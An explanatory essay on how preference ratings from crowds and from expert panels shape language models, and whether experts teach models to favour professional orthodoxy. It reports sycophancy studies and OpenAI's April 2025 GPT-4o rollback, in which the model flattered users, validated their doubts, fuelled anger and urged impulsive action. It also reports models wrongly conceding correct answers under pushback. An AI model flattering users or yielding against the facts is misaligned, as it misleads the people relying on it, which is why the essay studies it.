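# Do expert raters teach language models to favour professional orthodoxy?

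## How raters shape a model, and what flattering orthodoxy would mean

Companies that build large language models, which are programs that produce text, train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. At first, most raters were ordinary users or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Researchers found that such ratings can teach a model to agree with whoever is using it, a fault they call sycophancy. By 2026 the companies were also buying ratings from doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists, who can catch errors that lay raters miss. But specialists also bring the habits of their professions, so a model trained to please a panel of cardiologists might learn what cardiologists like to hear along with what is true about hearts.

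### From ratings to behaviour

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next words in a huge body of human writing. A model fresh from that stage reproduces whatever patterns the writing held, the harmful and foolish ones included. Developers then correct it, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

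1. Raters compare different answers to the same request and rank them, or simply pick the better of two.
2. Where several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts by some rule of aggregation, such as a majority vote.
3. The developer uses these records, the preference data, to train a second program called the reward model. It learns to predict the raters' choices, and it can then score any answer, including answers that no rater ever saw.
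4. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A panel's habits can enter at the third step. Suppose doctors compare pairs of answers about chest pain and keep choosing the one that puts the warning signs first. The reward model is given their choices but not their reasons, so it will pick up any feature of the text that tends to go with winning. Ideally that means the warning signs, but it may also mean length, a confident tone or a mention of the current guideline. Training then pushes the language model toward all of these. Some developers use a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model, but the raters' habits still carry over.

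So the choice of raters matters a great deal. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how crowd and expert labels differ, describes every preference benchmark as depending on a hiring decision, which developers usually report in an appendix and never mention again. Coyne makes the related complaint that developers seldom say what they want raters for. There are at least three possibilities. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for. They may supply evidence about something. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have a kind of authority to decide how the system behaves.

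Expert raters seem to supply evidence, since nobody hires a cardiologist as a sample of the public. Coyne notes that a rater's evidence can be about a fact or about what some community believes. This distinction matters a great deal for expert panels, because a cardiologist's vote for an answer may show that the treatment works or only that cardiologists believe it works, and the preference data look the same in both cases.

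### What lay ratings teach

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's habit of siding with a view the user has stated or hinted at, even when that view conflicts with the facts or good judgement. Other researchers use the word more broadly, to include emotional validation or praise beyond what the work merits, even where no fact is at stake. In both senses, the model sacrifices accuracy or judgement to please the person it is addressing. Crowd flattery is the part of this behaviour that a model learns from lay raters and users.

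The classic evidence for crowd flattery comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

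To find out whether raters contributed to this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 described how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to these descriptions. This statistical model estimates how far each feature shifts an answer's chance of winning when the others stay fixed. They started by assuming that each feature was as likely to hurt an answer as to help it.

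The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors that raters would choose an answer, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%, so the result doesn't show that raters value agreement above all else. They rewarded both agreement and truth, which becomes a problem when the user's beliefs are false.

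In a second experiment in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues tested that case using 266 misconceptions. They asked crowd workers without internet access to choose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and a polished answer that agreed with the user. Each polished answer was selected as the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers mostly chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

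These workers could not always tell a good argument for a falsehood from a good argument for the truth. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes did not come from enjoying agreement. Expertise more obviously fixes trouble judging arguments than a taste for agreement. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers needed to go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings", which is roughly the case for hiring specialists.

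"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" is cautious about how much to blame raters. Training harder against the reward model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was also present before that stage began, so earlier stages must have contributed.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later narrowed the claim further in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta. They start from the point that agreement is often right. If a user is correct about the facts, the answer should say so, and a rater who prefers that answer has made no mistake. The researchers therefore built an automatic grader that first classifies the user's claim (valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on) and then places each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader agreed with the majority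 of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

They ran it over three public collections of lay ratings. Their measure is the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer, minus the share won by the less agreeable one. A positive figure means raters leaned toward validation.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Crowd workers playing the user | Real users of an open website | Annotators in five countries |
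| All comparisons | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three collections, the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. HH-RLHF, the collection Sharma and colleagues had used, shows the largest overall lean towards the more agreeable answer, and that lean is much stronger on valid factual claims than on invalid moral ones. The Chatbot Arena results are the worrying ones, because users who put forward a mistaken view of a moral question or a personal dispute clearly preferred the answer that took their side. In such cases, Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the answer that did not take the user's side.

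Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution, however, that raters may reward agreement for good reasons, because many of the claims are valid, and still teach a model to agree whether or not a claim is valid. They could not check this because they audited the ratings and did not train a model on them. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that training can amplify a bias in the reward, so a small bias in the data could still have a large effect on the model. Unwarranted agreement also has sources other than raters. In a separate test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about seven percentage points, with no new ratings involved.

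Crowd raters do favour flattery, but less strongly and less consistently than is usually claimed. The results differ considerably across the three collections, which matters to anyone choosing a panel. Because the collections used different raters, questions and instructions, the table cannot show which of these caused the variation. It does suggest that a lean toward validation depends on how the ratings are collected, and that a developer can change it. None of the three collections used a panel of specialists.

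### The trade in expert ratings

Specialists are now a large part of the market. Recruiters advertise rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts make up 30% of participants. Start-ups contract with lawyers, PhD holders and medical doctors mainly to grade the answers that AI models generate, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

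Mercor is one of those start-ups. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), it pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million every day, or over $130 each. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), the company's chief executive, claims a network of more than five million experts and reports a valuation of $20 billion. The people working on a given day are a small fraction of that network, which is itself a small fraction of the professions it draws on. These contractors presumably answered a recruiter's advertisement and had hours to spare, and nothing about that process makes them a fair sample of the opinions in their field.

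Foody also distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it under its own policies and standards. Professional work requires both, and the second calls for conformity. A law firm that pays for a model to draft contracts in its house style wants the model to favour that style. Conformity becomes a problem when a user asks what is true or wise and gets the profession's customary answer.

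### Three forms of orthodoxy flattery

Orthodoxy flattery means favouring the answer that a professional panel likes by more than the evidence warrants. When most competent people in a field agree, their agreement is itself evidence, and often the best that an outsider can get. A model that ignored it would be worse than one that relied on it too heavily. Excessive reliance can be hard to see, because sometimes the conclusion is right and only the confidence is too high.

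In the 1990s many doctors advised women past menopause to take hormones to protect their hearts, based largely on observational studies, which compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not. In 2002 a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, reported that the combined hormone pills gave no such protection. A panel of doctors in 1995 might have compared two answers, one that recommended hormones for the heart and one that called the benefit plausible but unproven. The second answer matched the evidence better, so a panel that preferred the first because it matched common practice would have been teaching a model orthodoxy flattery. A panel today that prefers an answer denying that the measles vaccine causes autism is also favouring the mainstream view. But this preference is justified deference, which a model should learn, because large studies in several countries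 looked for a link and found none.

Raters may favour their own school of thought, meaning a group within a profession that shares a framework which other competent members reject. Suppose every rater on a panel practises cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on a patient's present thoughts and habits. When the question is about a phobia of spiders, they prefer the answer that recommends gradual exposure to spiders, a technique from their own tradition. Trials support exposure for phobias well, so the preference is sound even though it also suits their school. When the question is about depression, they prefer the answer that presents cognitive behavioural therapy as the only serious talking treatment. Trials comparing it with other established therapies for depression have mostly found small differences or none, so here the panel is rewarding its own framework. The raters and their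 loyalties are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell flattery from deference without also looking at the evidence.

A model can learn to repeat beliefs that raters never discuss because they all hold them. For years most clinicians assumed that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, were about equally reliable for every patient. In 2020 researchers reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Before then, a panel of doctors could have approved many answers that took a reassuring reading at face value, without any sense of having chosen a side. Shared assumptions can also be good. Doctors take it for granted that a randomised trial outweighs a testimonial, and a model that absorbs that assumption has learned something true about evidence.

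The usual check on rating quality is whether raters agree, and it fails in the oximeter case. Coyne observes that agreement on a factual question suggests raters are converging on a real standard. But raters can also agree because they all make the same mistake, and averaging their ratings does not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about a different cause of bias, the conditions under which people rate. If all the raters share those conditions, the resulting bias may run in the same direction for everyone, and quality control that relies on agreement will leave it in place. The argument also applies to professional training, which raters from the same profession largely share. If five doctors all trust the oximeter, they will agree on the label, and the check will not catch the error.

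### An absent panel

In ordinary sycophancy, the model's reply depends on what the user has written, so researchers can look for it by changing what the user says. When Sharma and colleagues added a line in which the user said they liked or disliked a passage, the model's feedback shifted.

With orthodoxy flattery, the people whose approval shaped the answer did their rating months ago and take no part in the conversation. A patient, a nurse and a sceptic may all ask the same question and get the same answer, equally slanted towards the profession's view, so varying the user's opinion may reveal nothing. If the user belongs to the profession and shares its view, flattering the user and flattering the profession produce the same reply. The two can be distinguished only when the user disagrees with the profession.

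A sycophancy test can also miss a model's deference to professional opinion when the user dissents from that opinion. Suppose a woman tells the model trained on the doctors of 1995 that she doubts hormones will protect her heart, and the model politely and firmly corrects her. To score that exchange for sycophancy, a grader such as the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues built needs a prior judgement of whether her claim is valid. In 1995 that judgement would probably have come from the same profession as the panel, so her claim would have been labelled mistaken and the model would have received full marks for disagreeing with her.

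## What expert raters gain over a crowd

Hiring specialists is worth the risk of teaching a model their orthodoxy only if they judge answers better than a crowd does. Researchers can easily show that experts and lay raters disagree, but showing that the experts judge better is harder because in most collections of ratings nobody knows who was right.

### How often experts and crowds disagree

*Whose Gold?* measures how often experts and crowd workers disagree in MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened domain experts rated each comparison. On 2,885 comparisons, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, which meant the study didn't need a rule for settling disagreements within a pair. The experts and the crowd gave different labels on 23.6% of this subset. They chose opposite winners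 on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pair chose a winner and the other called a tie. Yet ranking the six models by expert labels or by crowd labels produced the same order.

Both results can hold because a ranking depends only on total wins. Suppose two models meet 1,000 times and the experts reverse the crowd's verdict 92 times. If 46 reversals favour each model, neither model's total changes. If the split is 56 to 36, one model gains 20 wins and the other loses 20, which changes their order only if fewer than 40 wins separated them.

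In MultiPref, switching raters changed the models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points but left their ranking the same, partly by luck. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. *Whose Gold?* estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing rank, and that with twenty a change would be almost certain.

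Reward models learn from each comparison rather than from each model's total, so differences between raters that cancel out in a ranking can still affect training. Suppose doctors mark down friendly answers that leave out a drug interaction and mark up curt ones that mention it. If all six models write both kinds of answer, the ranking may not change, but a reward model trained on the doctors' choices can learn to favour answers that mention the interaction. *Whose Gold?* offers this as a conjecture and does not train a reward model to test it.

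The conjecture needs a qualification, because a reward model also averages over all the comparisons that share some feature. It will therefore tend to learn consistent differences between experts and crowds rather than random slips, which are common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people like a chatbot to use its memories of them, ten raters repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

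A rater who picks the better answer four times in five, and otherwise errs at random, would be exactly that consistent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If all four MultiPref raters were like this, experts and crowd workers alike, both pairs would be unanimous for the same answer on about 41% of comparisons and for opposite answers on about 5%. They would therefore disagree on roughly 11% of the comparisons where each pair was unanimous. This calculation is crude, since it ignores ties and takes its error rate from another task, but it shows that random error alone could produce a figure like 9.2%.

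In a second collection, MT-Bench, *Whose Gold?* compared the benchmark's own authors with experts they had recruited, so neither group was an ordinary crowd. The two groups still chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 cases where each group was unanimous. The rate of disagreement between two panels is therefore a poor measure of expertise, and it doesn't measure accuracy because neither collection has an answer key.

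### Tests with a known answer

Diagnoses from medical images can be checked against known answers. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. They were right 69.7% of the time unaided. An AI system then offered a diagnosis for each photograph, ten of them right and two wrong. Some participants saw only the diagnosis, while others also read an explanation written by a language model. Among those who read the explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right. But the explanation also made wrong diagnoses more harmful. They lowered accuracy by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 points without it.

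The researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs in their own words. Wrong suggestions from the AI hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. Part of this apparently strong resistance to persuasive errors may be an artefact, because the doctors put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

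The 320 medical students who did the doctors' task offer a fairer comparison. Xu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, the share of people who were right only when the AI was right was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors. Experience does seem to protect modestly against plausible errors.

The share of doctors who deferred completely to the AI was also 19 percentage points higher when they saw its diagnosis and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they made their own first. Raters of model answers usually work in the riskier order, since they read a finished answer before judging it. A developer could ask experts to write down their own conclusion before showing them the model's.

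Translation is closer to ordinary rating work, though its reference labels come from experts. The Conference on Machine Translation, which runs an annual competition, often used crowd workers and later prioritised professional translators. According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), earlier research found that crowd workers missed subtle errors and that professionals were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

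In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 600 English–Russian translations, two for each of 300 source texts. They used two professional linguists' markings as the reference for scoring a third linguist, bilingual assessors with no training in translation, and the conference's own annotators.

| | Reference errors found | Severe errors found | Marked errors that matched the reference | Better translation picked |
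|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional linguist | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Assessors, seeing both translations | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 68.0% |
| Assessors, seeing one at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Conference annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 61.9% | 42.7% |

The linguist was clearly better than the assessors at finding errors and picking the better translation. But the assessors scored 7.5 points higher at finding errors when they could see both translations, and the linguist, who could also see both, scored another 7.5 points higher. Changing the layout therefore improved error-finding as much as professional training did. The conference annotators followed a different procedure, so their low scores are partly due to their instructions.

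Even the professional missed more than half of the errors that colleagues had marked. Because the scores use those colleagues' marks as the reference, they also reward agreement with the colleagues' preferences. An assessor loses points for missing a mistranslated verb, and also for accepting a phrase that linguists happen to dislike.

A crowd of lay people can also filter out a good deal of bad advice, but it may be least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of 115 people reading medical advice from a chatbot, most participants recognised accurate advice. When the advice about a rash was wrong, 58% rejected it and 22% accepted it. They did worse with wrong advice about chest pain, which 42% rejected and 27% accepted.

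### When a language model stands in for the expert

Specialists are expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead, which is a language model that grades other models' answers. The best automatic evaluators that Popov and colleagues built matched a professional linguist at finding translation errors, for about a twentieth of the cost. They were less accurate at picking the better translation overall (69.3%, against the linguist's 75.3%).

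However, a judge may not share an expert's preferences. *Whose Gold?* tested three judges on samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, showing them every pair of answers in both orders. On comparisons where a judge made the same choice in both orders, all three judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Where the crowd and the experts disagreed, the judge that leaned most towards the crowd agreed with the crowd 46% of the time, with the experts 34%, and with neither in the remaining cases.

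Suppose a developer pays cardiologists to rate 2,000 comparisons and then has an automated judge label another 200,000. If the judge's labels reflect lay taste, so will most of the training data, yet the developer may still describe the model as trained on expert judgement. To detect the problem, the developer needs to compare the judge's labels with the cardiologists' own, because a check against "human raters" won't reveal it if those raters were crowd workers.

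The cause of the lean is unknown. *Whose Gold?* suggests that the judges may have absorbed crowd preferences from their own training data, but the paper had no access to that data. It first attributed the lean to noise in the labels, then withdrew the explanation because the most consistent judges showed the smallest lean. The judges also had a larger fault, which was that they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped.

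An older experiment found a wider gap. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Lay users given the same questions agreed with GPT-4 about 80% of the time.

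The experts' written reasons suggest that they caught harmful advice of a kind GPT-4 often overlooked. One psychologist, for example, condemned an answer for telling someone what condition they probably had on the basis of a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat a longer answer as a clearer one. The experts liked answers that told people to consult a dietitian or a therapist, which may be good advice but also suits those professions.

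GPT-4 is a weak judge by current standards, and newer judges agree more closely with experts. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts graded 50 exam answers, and the combined grades of several LLM judges were closer to the average of any two experts' grades than the third expert's were. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 judge matched the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs of research reports. Ten pairs are too few to settle much, but evidently not every LLM judge has a built-in lean toward the crowd. A judge that follows experts closely will also copy their orthodoxy.

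### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, while preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, OpenAI had to weigh its users' enthusiasm against its own testers' unease. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is informative. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

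Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The expert testers who also tried it were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, rather than experts in a field such as medicine or law. Some of them said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy at this stage, so it had only these vague misgivings to weigh against the favourable results, and it decided to launch the model.

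The rollout began on 24 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer one, it called the launch the wrong decision and promised that concerns about behaviour could block future launches even when user tests looked good.

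This is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, though weaker evidence in favour of experts. The testers were right about one launch, but OpenAI did not publish how often they have similar doubts about models that turn out well. It also could not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because the update combined several changes. Unlike the click data, the testers could notice a fault that nobody had set out to measure.

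### Clinicians and conversations about distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a much larger use of outside specialists. The company reported having a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this project by writing ideal answers, analysing and rating the models' responses, or giving general advice.

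One of the published examples suggests why a company might want clinicians as raters. A frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to someone. A user in that state might well give the answer a thumbs-down and prefer one that confirmed their belief.

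Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 responses to deliberately difficult conversations. They found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired answers in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI itself estimates that the updated model broke the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often, but its baseline for real traffic is an earlier version of GPT-5.

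These are large improvements on conversations where mistakes are dangerous. They don't show how much the clinicians contributed, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways and no lay panel judged the same responses. Clinicians also judged whether the responses had improved, and there is no record of what happened to users afterwards.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements about whether a response was desirable. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree at least half the time. So the panel shared a standard, but on about a quarter of judgements the label depended on which clinician gave it.

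### Where expertise adds little

A professional title can be too broad to show whether a rater has the right expertise. The qualified primary care doctors in the skin study averaged six years of experience, yet they rarely named the right disease from a photograph. The test was hard because they could not examine the patient or ask about symptoms, but a rater judging a written answer about a rash often has even less information. Developers need dermatologists for questions like these, and a panel labelled "doctors" may give them false reassurance.

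Expertise also matters less when one answer is plainly better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared answers from physicians and from ChatGPT to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, so the beginner's choices would have done almost as well as the expert's for training a reward model. They disagreed much more about factual errors, which the expert saw in 56% of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 46% and the advanced evaluator in 33%. The study had no answer key, so it is unclear whose count was right. But the results suggest that asking an expert only which answer is better misses much of what the expert notices.

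Readers may be better judges of style than experts. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that lay people rated doctors' answers slightly harder to understand (4.32 on a five-point scale) than an AI's (4.53 or more). But they also trusted AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as much as answers written by doctors, which is a reason not to leave every judgement to readers. It would make sense to ask patients whether an answer is clear and doctors whether it is true. The doctors should not know who wrote the answer, since experts in the study rated AI answers higher when the source was hidden.

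Tired or hurried experts probably lose some of their advantage, though how much is unclear. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that human annotators had particular trouble marking errors in detail, and it recommends better training and less tiring procedures. Money alone doesn't solve the problem, since *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered specialists $250 an hour and still found high agreement difficult to reach. It told the specialists to look for omissions and concentrate on major errors.

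One way to save expert time is to have a model do the grading and specialists check its work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right, so the review did little to separate accurate assessments from inaccurate ones.

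## Whether experts favour orthodox work when quality is held equal

Specialists notice more in an answer than lay raters do, but they also have opinions about what good work in their field looks like. To test whether those opinions affect their ratings, researchers have shown experts orthodox and unorthodox versions of the same scientific papers and statements about economics. They have also run a less strict test with grant proposals. None of these experts was rating a language model's answers, but they were doing a similar job, and some came from the professions that supply expert panels.

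### The same trial with a different remedy

For *A randomised controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy* (2000), Resch, Ernst and Garrow invented a short report of a placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant. They wrote two versions that differed only in whether the remedy was hydroxycitrate, which passed for an orthodox drug, or homeopathic sulphur. According to the journalist Geoff Watts, the request for a review arrived on the headed paper of a nutrition journal that Garrow edited, and the supposed authors worked at an institute in Vienna that did not exist.

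The researchers sent 398 reviewers one of the two versions and got back 141 usable forms. The odds of a high rating for importance were about three times as great for the drug version as for the homeopathic one. With so few forms, that figure is very uncertain, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1 to about 8. On a separate sliding scale, the median rating was 67% for the drug version and 57% for the homeopathic one.

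Reviewers also scored eight aspects of the paper, including its methods, discussion and reliability. According to Watts, none of these scores differed significantly between the versions. The reviewers seem to have given the homeopathic trial a lower overall rating without finding anything in particular wrong with it. Garrow was surprised that the gap in the overall ratings was so small. He thought that a well-run trial of an unconventional treatment would still have a good chance of being published in an orthodox journal, and that journals published few such trials because few people ran them.

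After Ernst wrote about the study in a magazine for scientists, Green replied in *Biased Reviewers* that it had rigged the outcome by advertising one treatment as unconventional. That criticism seems unfair, since each reviewer saw only one version and took it for a real submission. But Green also asked whether there was any scientific reason to expect the unconventional remedy to work against obesity. If there was none, the lower rating may not have reflected bias.

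### When a lower rating is reasonable

Science-Based Medicine's *Plausibility bias* puts Green's point in statistical terms: a positive trial of a highly implausible treatment is much more likely to be a false positive than a positive trial of a plausible one. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 200 work. Their trials detect 80% of the working drugs and wrongly report an effect for 5% of the useless ones. Then 160 working drugs and 40 useless ones test positive, so 80% of the positive results are correct.

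Now suppose that only one remedy in a hundred works. Of 1,000 remedies, eight of the ten that work test positive, and so do about 50 of the 990 that don't. A positive result is now right only about 14% of the time, even though the trials are as good as before, so a reviewer would be wrong to find both reports equally credible. Even one in a hundred may be too high, because many homeopathic remedies are so dilute that none of the original substance is likely to remain. By this reckoning, the reviewers of the sulphur paper were, if anything, too lenient.

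Homeopaths have complained that such prior disbelief is itself a prejudice. *Plausibility bias* (2012), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence, replies that it is a bias toward reality. The post has the stronger argument on homeopathy, because the doubt rests on chemistry that was established for other reasons. But not every professional doubt deserves the same respect. In the early 1980s, most gastroenterologists thought it implausible that bacteria caused stomach ulcers, and they were wrong. A reviewer who marks down an unlikely claim is reasoning correctly from a starting belief, but that belief may only be a habit of the profession.

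A low prior is a reason to doubt that a finding is true, but not that the researchers randomised their patients properly. If a reviewer lowers the score for methods because the conclusion seems unlikely, an editor who also finds it unlikely will count the same doubt twice. The eight component scores matter because they help show whether reviewers did this. The reviewers of the sulphur trial apparently did not mark down its methods for this reason. The reliability score is harder to explain, since a reviewer with a low prior should have lowered it. With around 70 forms for each version, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

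The overall rating is also hard to interpret because the lowest point on the importance scale was "trivial even if true", which implies that reviewers should assume the finding is true. A homeopathic remedy that worked would overturn much of chemistry and be far more important than another diet drug, so reviewers who took the wording literally should have rated the sulphur higher. Presumably most of them blended importance with credibility, so we can't tell how much of the ten-point gap reflects reasonable doubt and how much reflects distaste.

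Other reviewers have failed the stricter test. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment made a difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference and gave its methods a lower score. No prior belief about the treatment justifies the lower score, because the methods were the same. The experiment concerns a preference for positive results rather than for orthodoxy, but it shows that a study's conclusion can affect how experts judge the methods behind it.

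An older experiment by the psychologist Michael Mahoney comes closer to the question of rival schools. *An interview with Irismar Reis de Oliveira* recounts that Mahoney asked 75 reviewers to referee manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective. A defender of the reviewers could again appeal to their prior beliefs, but reviewers from a rival school could be defended in the same way, so a manuscript's rating would depend on which school the editor asked.

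### Economists and the name on a statement

Economics has competing schools of thought, and most of its disputes can't be settled with facts from natural sciences such as chemistry. In *Who said or what said*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements on subjects such as inequality, free markets and the methods of economics. For each participant, the researchers randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream thinker or one further from the mainstream, or gave no source. Some economists, for instance, saw a passage from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* attributed to Karl Marx.

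The longer working paper, *Who Said or What Said* (Javdani and Chang, 2019), reports that economists' agreement averaged 3.6 on a five-point scale when statements were attributed to a mainstream source. Attributing them to a less mainstream source lowered average agreement by 0.26 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the share who strongly agreed by 5.7 percentage points. Removing the name lowered average agreement more, by 0.41 points, or 35% of a standard deviation. Agreement fell for 12 of the 15 statements with a less mainstream name and for all 15 with no name.

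Statements with no name attached scored lowest, with a less mainstream name adding about 0.15 points and a mainstream name adding 0.41. This suggests that economists gave credit to any named scholar, and more to those in the mainstream. If they were simply punishing heterodoxy, anonymous statements should have scored above those attributed to heterodox thinkers. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because participants who saw no names saw none throughout the survey, and the researchers had told them that the aim was to judge content alone.

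Much of the effect may therefore come from deference to eminence. Vernon Smith and colleagues (2022) tested such deference with orthodoxy held constant, in a field experiment that invited more than 3,300 people to review a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Of the reviewers shown only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those shown no name and 65% of those shown only the associate's. All of them were given the same text, so a panel that seems to favour a doctrine may partly be responding to authors' reputations.

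Javdani and Chang attribute the effect of removing a name mainly to authority bias and the effect of changing it mainly to ideological bias. It is a separate question whether either effect is actually a bias.

### Can the economists be defended?

Marginal Revolution's *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019), a post on an economics blog, objects that deferring to authority may be "the rational Bayesian move". A Bayesian starts from a prior belief and adjusts it in proportion to the evidence. If mainstream economists have more often been right, their endorsement is evidence, and a sensible reader should agree more with what they endorse. Javdani and Chang's working paper discusses this explanation for several pages, although the post says they did not consider it. The paper offers three tests, which settle less than Javdani and Chang believe.

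One test assumes that if a mainstream name carried better information, economists who saw one would be more confident in their verdicts. They were not, but this doesn't rule out that the names were informative, because someone who knows that one newspaper is careful and another careless can be equally confident in believing the first and doubting the second. Javdani and Chang use nearly the same example, with Fox News and the New York Times, to illustrate ideological bias, but it describes a well-informed reader just as well.

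Another test compares specialists in a statement's subject with other economists. Specialists already know the evidence, so the name of a statement's source should influence them less, yet it influenced both groups about equally. But the researchers identified specialists by matching participants' research areas to the statement, which may have picked up little real knowledge. The people classed as specialists were only 5% of a standard deviation more confident than the rest. Specialists may also know better than outsiders which sources have a good record, which would make a name more informative to them.

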